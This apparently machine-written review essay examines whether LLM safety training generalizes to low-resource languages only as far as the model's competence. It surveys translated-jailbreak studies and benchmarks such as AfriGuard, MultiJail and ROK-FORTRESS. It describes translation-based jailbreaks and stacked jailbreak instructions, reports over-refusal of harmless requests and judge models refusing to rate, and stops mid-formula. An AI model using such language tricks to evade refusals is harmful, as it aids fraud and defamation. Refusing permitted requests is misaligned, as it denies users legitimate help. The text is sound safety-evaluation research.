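# Does safety training generalize only as far as a model's competence?

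## The claim and what is needed to test it

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests and to act on chosen values. Most of the text in this safety training is English, but the models answer in dozens of languages, and many also handle dialects, encoded text, images and speech. Each kind of input is a domain. How far safety training carries over from one domain to another is still disputed. One proposed answer, the competence hypothesis, is that it carries over only as far as the model is competent in the new domain, meaning that the model understands the input and can perform ordinary tasks with it.

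Suppose a user asks in English for a letter to a colleague's employer falsely accusing the colleague of theft. A model with safety training will usually decline. If the user makes the same request in Yoruba, a West African language, the model may decline again or it may write the letter. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models the same 572 harmful requests in 14 languages, translated the responses into English and had a classifier label each one as a refusal or not. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the English requests and 82.9% of the Yoruba ones. The figures were 9.6% and 74.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.4% and 56.6% for Gemma-2-9B.

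These compliance rates count every response that is not a refusal, so they do not distinguish a usable letter in Yoruba from a bad one or from a response unrelated to the request.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model's training begins with pretraining, in which it predicts each next token (a word or word fragment) in an enormous body of text, and each error slightly adjusts its internal settings. The model learns languages, facts and skills this way, and it learns more of them where text is plentiful. Pretraining alone does not teach it to refuse harmful requests reliably.

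That habit comes from safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example responses to requests, including refusals. In learning from preferences, people or another model compare alternative responses, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both methods need many annotated examples. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026), a review of 50 studies, found that most languages lack them. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis et al., 2025) examined the published reports of 24 top-ranked models. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports mentioned safety training and adversarial testing in several languages, though some developers may do more than they report. If a developer trains a model only on English refusals, its behavior in Yoruba depends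 on how that training generalizes.

The model processes a request in a few dozen successive steps, called layers. At each layer it computes an activation, which is a vector of numbers, for each token. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, write h_k(x) for the activation at the last token of request x in layer k. Researchers can use activations to check whether a model processes harmful and harmless requests differently even when it answers both. They can also change activations while the model runs. Shifting them along one direction, called the refusal direction, makes the model refuse more or less often.

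Competence is harder to measure. Developers seldom publish how much Yoruba or Thai is in their pretraining data, so most studies instead use how much text exists in each language. Aziz and colleagues use each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They count a language as high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, uses an older scale from 0 to 5. English is in class 5, Polish in class 4 and Yoruba in class 2, although Yoruba has more speakers than Polish. Studies do not always label a language the same way. Wang and colleagues list Polish among their mid- and low-resource languages, while Aziz and colleagues count it as high-resource.

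Even so, the rough measure has some relation to compliance. On Qwen2.5-14B, Ivanova found compliance rates of 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian (class 3), 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir (class 1) and 92.0% in Tajik (class 1). Belarusian has fewer speakers than Tajik, but it is closely related to Russian, and a model that reads Russian well can probably understand much of it. If so, a model's competence in a language can be higher than the amount of text in that language would lead us to expect.

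### Three abilities under one word

"Competence" runs together at least three abilities, and the forged accusation needs all of them kept apart.

The model first has to understand the request, which means working out that the Yoruba sentence asks for a letter and what the letter should contain. A model that treats the sentence as a translation exercise has understood some of the words but missed the request.

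Recognising the harm in a request takes more than understanding what the user wants. A model could understand that the user wants a letter about a theft but miss the half-sentence saying that the theft never happened. Wording and culture matter too. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers check translated requests, and the checkers found a few that were accurate but sounded less threatening than the English original.

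Carrying out the request is a separate ability, which here means writing a fluent and believable letter in Yoruba. A model may well read a language better than it writes it, and a request for working computer code or a chemical procedure calls for skills that have little to do with the language of the request.

A well-founded refusal depends on understanding the request and recognising the harm, while useful help with a harmful request depends on understanding it and being able to carry it out. A model's score on translated exam questions, a common measure of competence, blends understanding with carrying out and does not test the recognition of harm. A model that has recognised harm must still turn that recognition into a refusal, which is a further step that none of the three abilities covers.

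### The competence hypothesis and its rivals

Read literally, the competence hypothesis means only that safety training generalizes no further than a model's competence. This is close to a truism, because a model cannot refuse a request for being harmful if it cannot understand the request. (It can still refuse for worse reasons, such as failing to parse the request.) The more interesting version is that safety training generalizes as far as competence allows. A model that handles Yoruba as well as English would then distinguish harmful from harmless requests equally well in both languages. Refusals of harmful requests should fall as competence falls, and a developer who improves a model's Yoruba should get safer behaviour in Yoruba as a by-product. Wang and colleagues explain their own results in roughly this way. They suggest that outside English, the activations for harmful and harmless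 requests often lie too close together, which weakens the signal to refuse.

The oldest rival view is that safety training generalizes less far than competence. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for cases in which a model's abilities extend to a domain and its safety training does not. It studied GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both long superseded, but the argument does not depend on those models. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model gains abilities that safety training never covered. If that is right, the worst domains would be those where the model is competent and safety examples are missing. As competence falls from there, refusals would stay rare and the answers would get worse. Wei and colleagues also expected that making models larger would not solve the problem and might aggravate it, since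 larger models have more abilities that safety training can miss. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they restrain.

Another rival explanation is that the model recognizes the harm but fails to act on it. When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, the answer alone does not show whether the model missed the harm or recognized it and failed to refuse. Aziz and colleagues tried to separate the two. Across three models and 23 languages, the share of harmful requests refused was 87.9% in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Yet a measure of harmfulness built from activations in high-resource languages still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages well above chance. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*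 (2026) similarly suggests that models which refuse in English but comply in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa have a mechanism for refusing that low-resource input does not trigger. If this explanation is correct, refusal should fail before recognition does as competence falls. The problem would also be easier to fix, because a developer could adjust how the model uses a signal it already has. However, the fact that a researcher can read a distinction from the activations does not prove that the model uses it.

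The last rival explanation is that the gap between languages depends mainly on which data and targets a company chose for safety training. Two models of equal competence in Swahili may then behave quite differently, and safety might show no steady trend as competence falls. Zhang and colleagues report the evidence here that is hardest to reconcile with the competence hypothesis. They tested 61 configurations (each a model at a given sampling setting) from five developers in ten languages, and 22 were least safe in English, which is presumably among the best languages of all these models. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Incomprehension alone does not explain why they were safer in other languages, since it appeared in only 2.2% of responses from the Grok family, the only one the researchers audited for it.

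The safety gap between high-resource and low-resource languages is smaller on average in newer models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran an older multilingual safety test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, and found unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Individual models ranged from 1.5 percentage points safer in the low-resource languages to 17.4 points less safe, for the small Llama-3.1-8B. So the very large gaps in Yoruba should not be treated as typical of all current models and languages. Developers may have narrowed the gap by adding safety training in more languages. Or their models may have become good enough at Bengali, Swahili and Javanese for English safety training to carry over, as the competence hypothesis would predict. The rates of unsafe answers alone are not enough to tell which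 explanation is right.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) also provides mixed evidence. English-only safety training did not make models safe in other languages, even against the same categories of harm, so a developer's choice of training languages matters. But safety training transferred better between related languages such as Polish and Czech, which looks more like shared competence.

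Several of these accounts could hold for one model at once. Lemofouet and colleagues list uneven pretraining coverage, too little preference data from native speakers and poor transfer of safety representations among the causes of weak safety in low-resource languages, each of which fits a different account. Compliance rates per language are not enough to tell the accounts apart. A study also has to measure competence directly, on ordinary tasks in the domain, rather than infer it from the amount of training text. It has to include harmless requests, because refusal selectivity (the harmful refusal rate minus the harmless one) separates judgement from blanket refusal. Activations are needed to distinguish a model that fails to detect harm from one that detects it but does not act on it. The study also has to compare models from several developers, because otherwise the effects of one company's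 training choices can be mistaken for a property of the language.

### Why useful harm can peak at middling competence

Danger does not necessarily rise or fall steadily as competence increases. The invented numbers below illustrate why, for one model and one set of harmful requests in three domains. Useful harm is the chance that the model understands a request, times the chance that it does not refuse a request it has understood, times the quality of the answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

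| Domain (invented) | Understands | Does not refuse | Quality of answer | Useful harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High competence | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.044 |
| Middling competence | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.288 |
| Low competence | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.019 |

In the first domain, refusals keep harm down. In the last, the model hardly ever refuses, but it rarely understands the request and writes badly when it does. In the middle domain, the model is fairly capable but its refusals are weak, and it is about fifteen times as harmful as in the last. Improving the model's grasp of its weakest language only halfway would therefore make it more dangerous.

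A plain compliance rate would hide this. If the model never refused a request it had misunderstood, its compliance rates in the three domains would be 7%, 68% and 99%, and the domain where it gave the fewest useful harmful answers would look by far the worst. Something close to this happens in practice with requests in low-resource languages. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) counted 96.0% as successes when they checked only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when they scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

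The multiplication follows the scoring rule in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Under that rule, a refusal scores zero, and any other response scores the average of its specificity and persuasiveness, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Incoherent text therefore also scores zero. The rule has no separate term for understanding because understanding affects the quality of the answer.

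The competence hypothesis can also produce a peak in useful harm at intermediate competence, so such a peak does not prove mismatched generalization. Suppose competence is a number c from 0 to 1, and the chance of understanding a request, the quality of the answer and the chance of refusing a harmful request all equal c. Refusal then follows competence perfectly. Useful harm is c × (1 − c) × c, or c²(1 − c), which is zero at both ends and largest at c = 2/3. Evidence against the hypothesis would be a domain in which the model understands requests and writes answers as well as it does in English, but is worse at telling which requests to refuse.

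## Telling a safe model from one that does not understand

Counting refusals or harmful answers cannot by itself test the competence hypothesis, because a model that misunderstands a request may be recorded as safe even though its response doesn't depend on whether the request was harmful. It may produce unrelated text, which a study that counts only harmful answers will record as safe. Or it may refuse because the input is unlike most of its training text, which a study that counts only refusals will also record as safe.

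### Refusals, answers and responses that are neither

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) sent models harmful requests in English and in African languages, using machine translations that native speakers had corrected. A judge model, GPT-4.1, sorted the responses into harmful answers, refusals and "deflections", which neither refuse nor give the user what they asked for, typically because the model seems not to have understood. Averaged over 16 models and six African languages, harmful answers were about as common as in English (17.2% against 15.8%), but refusals were less common (62.7% against 78.1%) and deflections more common (20.1% against 6.1%).

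GPT-3.5, an old model, is the extreme case. Its harmful answers went from 39.9% in English to 38.1% in the African languages, so a study that counted only those would find no safety gap. But its deflections rose from 3.8% to 44.1%, so if they were counted as compliance along with the harmful answers, its compliance rate would rise from 44% to 82%.

A response is invalid if it neither refuses nor answers the request. Failing to understand the request is only one possible cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English requests, which it presumably understood, so it may have deflected some of them because it recognised them as harmful.

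The other measures need harmless requests too. Refusal selectivity is H − B, in percentage points, where H is the refusal rate on harmful requests and B is the rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones scores 100. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses nothing or refuses at random. Medical statisticians use the same quantity, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests. Selectivity doesn't measure whether the model's answers make sense. A model that refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one with nonsense would still score 100, so a study should report invalid responses as well.

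### Two ways to score zero

Aziz and colleagues used 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in each language, which makes it possible to work out selectivity for the models before any intervention:

| Model and language | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 89.5% | 0.4% | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Sinhala | 41.4% | 11.6% | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Yoruba | 43.5% | 39.8% | 3.7 |
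| Qwen2.5-7B, Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | −1.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, English | 97.9% | 2.0% | 95.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Swahili | 86.2% | 1.0% | 85.2 |

Qwen refuses harmful requests more often in Yoruba than in its other five low-resource languages, but it refuses harmless Yoruba requests almost as often, so the high refusal rate alone doesn't show that it is safer in Yoruba. Its selectivity, the gap between the two rates, is 3.7 points with a standard error of about 3, so it may not be distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones at all. Its selectivity in Amharic is also near zero, but there it refuses hardly any requests of either kind. Gemma refuses most harmful requests in Swahili and almost no harmless ones, which it could not do without some understanding of what they say.

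Models refuse harmless requests much less often in the other five low-resource languages in this dataset than in Yoruba, but Yoruba is not the only language with extra refusals. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which studied whether models act differently when a prompt hints at a test, found that they refused harmless prompts more often in Indic languages than in English in all 20 comparisons. The English rates were only 1.5% to 2.8%. For harmful prompts, only ten of the 20 differences were statistically significant, and they went in both directions. A refusal in an Indic language is therefore weaker evidence that the model recognised harm than a refusal in English.

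### AfriGuard

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct attempt to distinguish safe behaviour from poor language ability. It examines how far a model's linguistic capability determines whether it refuses unsafe requests and helps with safe ones. The dataset has about 2,000 prompts in each of ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

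For each language, the model Grok 3 wrote about 500 scenarios in English, set in a country where people speak that language, and then two safe and two unsafe prompts per scenario. One Swahili scenario concerns fraudsters who pose as aid organisations in Goma, in eastern Congo. A safe prompt asks how to register a charity there legally, and an unsafe one asks for a fraudulent fundraising email. The prompts differ in intent but not in topic, so a model cannot do well by reacting to the topic. Native speakers checked the scenarios and corrected the machine translations. Three of them per language then labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe. After teams with low agreement had reviewed their labels, the three were unanimous on 98.8% of prompts on average. Because a model wrote the original prompts, they may still not sound like what people in Goma would type.

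The first test measured whether models could label the prompts as harmful or safe. It included guard models, separate classifiers that screen what users send to a chatbot. Models were scored by F1, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less in the African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while the others tended to flag safe prompts. Closed general-purpose models generally did well, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English. The best open model was AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a Qwen model adapted to African languages, at 90.6%. Identifying which of ten categories a harm belonged to was much harder, and no model reached 60%.

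For ten models, GPT-5.6 Sol then judged actual responses, with separate scores from 0 to 100 for handling of safety and quality of language. Six of the ten show the range:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
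| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Azime and colleagues call many of the poor responses "incidental non-assistance". The model gives no harmful help, but only because its response is incoherent, incomplete, irrelevant or in the wrong language. They warn that studies of refusals may overestimate safety in low-resource languages if they ignore language quality.

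Without GPT-OSS 20B, the other nine models rank in the same order on safety as on language quality in the African languages. This appears to strongly support the competence hypothesis, but part of the agreement comes from the scoring. The judge's instructions rule out safety credit for a response that avoids harm only by being incoherent, so bad language lowers both scores. The two strongest models also lose far less safety than fluency. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna drops 2.1 points on safety and 12.8 on language. Refusing properly may depend less on writing a language well than on reading it well.

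AfriqueQwen3.5 9B is unusual in that it labels prompts well when asked to but scores only 55.1 for how it handles them. The two scales are not comparable, but the contrast fits the view that some models recognise harm without acting on it.

Azime and colleagues also fine-tuned small models on the dataset's prompts and responses. In the African languages, Tiny Aya Earth's safety score rose from 50.3 to 68.7 and AfriqueQwen3.5 4B's from 50.5 to 73.9. Language quality also rose, by 12 and 16 points, so it is unclear how much of the safety gain came from examples of refusal and how much from practice in the languages. In a second version of the training, the model first had to state whether the prompt was safe and name its category. This also helped Tiny Aya Earth, but it lowered AfriqueQwen3.5 4B's safety score to 38.5.

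### Errors from translation, judges and single samples

Most multilingual safety tests begin as English prompts, and translation can remove the harm. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, found that some harms survive translation almost intact while others distort or disappear. Native speakers who checked 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts from MultiJail, a widely used test, for Zhang and colleagues found notable problems or worse in 106 of them. One prompt about hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming it up, which a model should answer. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 English originals as benign or mostly harmless. Bad translations can ruin individual test items, but they do not account for the general pattern in Zhang and colleagues' study, where differences in translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular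 prompts were in one language than another.

Translation affects tests of competence too. *HealMed* (2026) compared machine-translated medical questions with versions that bilingual medical experts had revised. Scores on the multiple-choice and inference tasks changed by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, with some rising and others falling. When safety is compared with competence, translation can therefore distort both measurements.

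Automatic judges add a larger uncertainty. In the African-language study by Akinode and colleagues, three native speakers labelled each of 1,500 responses, and GPT-4.1 agreed with their majority 79.8% of the time in Swahili but only 57.0% in Amharic. Overall, it agreed 65% of the time, and two newer judges agreed 68% to 70% of the time. Few studies check this agreement in the languages where it matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, some of them only in English. It also cites evidence that GPT-4 tends to give higher scores when human opinions differ, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts.

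A model used as a judge may even refuse to give a judgement. When Azime and colleagues tried Claude Fable 5 as a judge, 70.8% of its judgements on unsafe African-language prompts failed or were blocked. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rate was 36.3% on those prompts and 5.2% on unsafe English ones. They chose GPT-5.6 Sol partly because its judgements almost never failed or were blocked. Human reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of its labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, but they were checking labels already assigned, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.

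The effect on published results can be large. Wang et al. and Aziz et al. both tested Gemma-2-9B on the same 572 harmful requests. Their refusal rates differ by less than two percentage points in English, but in Yoruba, Wang et al.'s compliance rate implies a refusal rate of 43.4%, while Aziz et al. report 66.6%. One study classified English translations of the responses, the other used GPT-4o-mini as a multilingual judge, and their generation settings may also have differed. An audit found that Aziz et al.'s judge overcounted refusals. People disagreed with 32 of the 146 it had marked. The selectivity figures above have the same uncertainty, although errors that affect harmful and harmless requests equally would largely cancel out.

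Finally, a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Zhang and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt to fit their item response model, which separates a model's general safety from the difficulty of prompts and languages. In a simulation with one known underlying factor, that factor accounted for 24% of the variation with a single response per prompt and 73% with ten. Real responses varied more between attempts in low-resource languages, so a single response is least reliable there.

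### Poor stand-ins for competence

The amount of web text in a language does not show how well a particular model will perform in it. Gemma's selectivity ranges from 36.2 in Yoruba to 85.2 in Swahili across the six languages that Aziz and colleagues class as low-resource. Performance also varies on the ordinary tasks in HealMed, which groups Thai, Swahili and Zulu as lower-resource languages. Accuracy across its 14 models was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The gap between higher- and lower-resource languages was 26.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 9.7 points for Gemma-3-27B, although the two models had almost the same overall accuracy.

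Knowledge tests at least measure the model, but they can be too hard to detect basic understanding. Aziz and colleagues ran Global-MMLU, a multilingual four-option multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Gemma scored 28.9% in Swahili and Qwen scored 27.9% in Yoruba, yet their selectivity in those languages differs by more than 80 points. In Amharic, Gemma scored 23.1%, below chance, while refusing 72.7% of harmful requests and 14.4% of harmless ones. A model can probably follow a simple request in a language without being able to pass an exam in it, so these results don't show that safe behaviour hardly depends on competence.

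Translation quality is no better as a measure of whether a model understands a prompt. Aziz and colleagues translated their harmful prompts back into English and measured how similar they were to the originals. The scores were 92.4 out of 100 for Swahili, 92.1 for Amharic and 91.8 for Yoruba, although the same model behaves very differently in the three languages. Back-translation shows roughly whether the meaning survived translation into the language and back, and it does not involve the model under test.

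### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would measure whether the model understands the very requests used to test its safety. This turns the competence hypothesis into a numerical prediction. Suppose the model understands a share u of the requests in some language and treats those exactly as it does in English. Suppose also that it refuses the rest at some rate r, whether they are harmful or not. Then:

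- harmful refusal rate = u × H(English) + (1 − u) × r
- harmless refusal rate = u × B(English) + (1 − u) × r
- selectivity = u × selectivity(English)

Reflex refusals cancel out, whatever their rate. For Qwen in Yoruba, a selectivity of 3.7 against 89.1 in English would mean that the model understood only about 4% of the requests. If a direct check showed that it understood half of them, that would count against the hypothesis. For Gemma in Swahili, the implied share is 89%. The formula is simplified because understanding comes in degrees, and a model may react to one alarming word in a sentence it otherwise doesn't understand.

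The harmless requests in such a test should cover the same topics as the harmful ones, and native speakers should write or check both. Models should answer each request several times. Researchers should label refusals, harmful answers, useful harmless answers and invalid responses separately, and people should check the judge's labels in every language. They should also compare each request a model understands with its English version, because the requests it understands in Yoruba may be the easier ones.

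Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) come closest in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests in seven languages, each with the address of a web page that would help with it. A model could fetch the page or decline, and then had to respond. In a separate check without the web tool, the models had to summarise each request's goal in English. Four small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) correctly identified 99.2% of the goals of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

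After fetching the page, these small models gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% in the four low-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25%, but unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, which accounts for the drop in harmful ones. Nawal and colleagues then split the requests by whether the model had understood them, leaving out those about copyrighted text. When the model had understood the request, the rate of harmful answers was about the same in the low-resource languages (71.0%) as in English (67.9%). When it had not, the rate was 53.7%, compared with 63.8% in English. This is roughly what the competence hypothesis predicts, although the models gave harmful answers to two thirds of such requests even in English, so there was little safe behavior that could fail to carry over to other languages.

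The four closed models in the study (two Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1) fit the hypothesis less well. They fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but for harmful requests the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. Their selectivity in fetching, measured as the gap between harmless and harmful requests, shrank from 56.5 points to 22.0. In the comprehension check, which asked for a summary of the request, the larger and closed models recovered at least 60% of the goals in every low-resource language. Even if the closed models had treated every request they misunderstood as harmless, the formula would predict a gap of at least 34 points, so incomprehension as the check measures it is too small to explain the whole loss. But a model may be able to identify a goal when asked to without considering it when deciding whether to fetch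 a page.

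## Refusal rates across languages, 2023 to 2026

The claim that safety training fails in low-resource languages comes largely from three studies of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Each study translated harmful English requests and sorted GPT-4's responses into harmful answers, safe responses and responses that made no sense. Because the test sets were meant to contain only harmful requests, the studies cannot show whether GPT-4 refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones. However, the number of nonsensical responses gives a rough idea of whether GPT-4 failed to refuse because it had failed to understand.

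### GPT-4 in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, into 12 languages. They took one response to each request in each language, translated it back into English and labelled it by hand. The table gives their results for English and seven of the other languages. Its last column is the refusal rate excluding unclear responses.

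| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Refused, of clear responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 99% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% | 93% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 86% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 51% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 24% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 53% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 14% |

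The study is usually cited for a higher figure, 79%, which is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). The average for a single language in this group was 35%. The share answered in at least one language was 22% for the four medium-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource ones.

Yong and colleagues saw this as mismatched generalization, because GPT-4 knew enough Zulu to give harmful help in it. The Scots Gaelic results support this interpretation. Few of those responses were unclear, so GPT-4 presumably understood most of the requests, yet only about half of its clear responses were refusals. In Bengali, where the unclear share was only six points lower, 86% of clear responses were refusals. In Guarani, two thirds of the responses were unclear, but GPT-4 refused in about the same share of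 the rest as in Scots Gaelic. If refusal closely followed competence, the Scots Gaelic rate would be closer to the Bengali rate and higher than the Guarani rate. However, an on-topic answer is weak evidence of understanding, since a model can recognize the topic of a request and miss what makes it harmful.

GPT-4 gave harmful answers most often in Zulu, in which it was moderately competent. It did so less often in Hmong and Guarani, where it often just named the language or translated the request. This peak at intermediate competence is consistent with both the competence hypothesis and its main rival.

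*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a test of 315 requests that human translators put into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 0.95% of the requests in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), 4.1% in medium-resource languages (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and 10.2% in low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). For ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, the four rates were 0.6%, 4.3%, 11.3% and 14.9%.

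These rates are far below those for Zulu and Scots Gaelic, apparently mainly because the studies chose different languages. Both tested the same version of GPT-4, and they got nearly the same result in Bengali (13.3% and 12.7%) with different requests. One study counts Bengali as medium-resource and the other as low-resource, so a statement about "low-resource languages" can mean quite different things depending on how a study defines the term.

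Deng and colleagues also repeated the test with a well-known English jailbreak instruction added to each request. GPT-4's unsafe rate rose to 28% in English and averaged 41% in the other languages. A language's resource level mattered less than it had without the instruction, which they suggest is because the instruction dominated the model's decision.

The third study, by Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, described two "curses" of low-resource languages: GPT-4 gives more harmful answers in them and fewer relevant ones. They measured each with its own rate:

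- harmful rate = harmful answers / (harmful answers + refusals)
- following rate = 1 − irrelevant responses / all responses

In nine high-resource languages, the harmful rate was between 0% and 2% and the following rate between 98% and 100%. In nine low-resource languages, including Igbo, Javanese, Maori and Urdu, the harmful rate ranged from 25% to 38%, with an average of 30%, and the following rate from 65% to 82%, with an average of 74%. The paper's introduction gives these averages as 35% and 80%, which does not match its table. Multiplying the two rates for each language shows that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 22% of all low-resource requests.

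The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant responses, so a model cannot lower it by failing to understand requests. If GPT-4 had treated every request it understood as it did in French, the rate would have stayed near zero. Among the nine low-resource languages, the harmful rate had almost no relationship to the following rate (a correlation of about 0.05). GPT-4 was on topic least often in Kamba, a language of Kenya, but its harmful rate there was 28%, lower than in Javanese (34%), where it was on topic much more often. Nine languages in a narrow range can't rule out a connection, but they give little support to the strong form of the competence hypothesis. Shen and colleagues still blamed the shortage of pretraining text, partly because further safety training in low-resource languages helped little.

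### The same requests on newer models

*ROK-FORTRESS*, which is mainly a Korean and English test of national security risks, includes the repeat of MultiJail that found unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. The high-resource group includes English here, which it did not in 2023. The 13 models gave 81,900 responses, which works out at two per model for each translated request. These are the gaps between the two groups, with a plus sign where a model was less safe in the low-resource languages:

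| Model | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

Almost all of the average gap comes from the first three models. The other ten average −0.2 points. *ROK-FORTRESS* dates all 13 models to 2025 and 2026, but Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and EXAONE 3.5 came out in 2024, so two of the three large gaps belong to small and rather old models. The third belongs to Mistral Large 3, a large model from late 2025. The summary of these results is also a little too favourable, because it puts every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within one point, while Gemini 3 Pro has a gap of 2.8 points.

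The statistical tests are less useful than they appear. The average gap of 2.3 points has a reported p-value of 0.24, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if there were no real difference. But each group contains more than 24,000 responses, and a test that treated them all as independent would give a far smaller p-value. The results for single models are even stranger, since Qwen 3's 1.5-point gap is marked as significant and Llama 3.1-8B's 17.4-point gap is not. The size of the gaps is better evidence than the tests. Most large models have a gap of only a point or two, while GPT-4 in 2023 had a gap of more than six points between its high-resource and low-resource languages.

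However, a gap between languages can close because the less safe languages improve or because the safer ones get worse. GPT-4's unsafe rates in 2023 were 1% in English and 10% in the low-resource languages, and both of the new averages are above 20%. These levels are not comparable, because the mix of models changed and the instructions given to the judge probably did too. The repeat shows that most newer models have about the same unsafe rates in low-resource languages as in English and Chinese, but it does not show that low-resource languages became safer in absolute terms.

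It also covers only three low-resource languages, all widely spoken. Bengali has 285 million native speakers by Deng and colleagues' count. Gemma-2-9B has a gap of 0.7 points here, but it complied with more than half of the harmful requests in Yoruba in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

An average unsafe rate mixes the habits of the model, the difficulty of the requests and the effect of the language. Zhang and colleagues separated them with an item response model, a tool that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In their version the students are language models, the questions are MultiJail prompts, and a safe response counts as a correct answer:

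P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at x = 0. The first bracket describes the model and the second the difficulty of the prompt:

- θ_j is the general safety of model j, measured in English.
- δ_jL is the adjustment for that model in language L. A negative value means it is less safe there than its English behaviour and the language's general difficulty would suggest.
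- β_i is the hardness of prompt i in English, meaning how easily it draws an unsafe answer.
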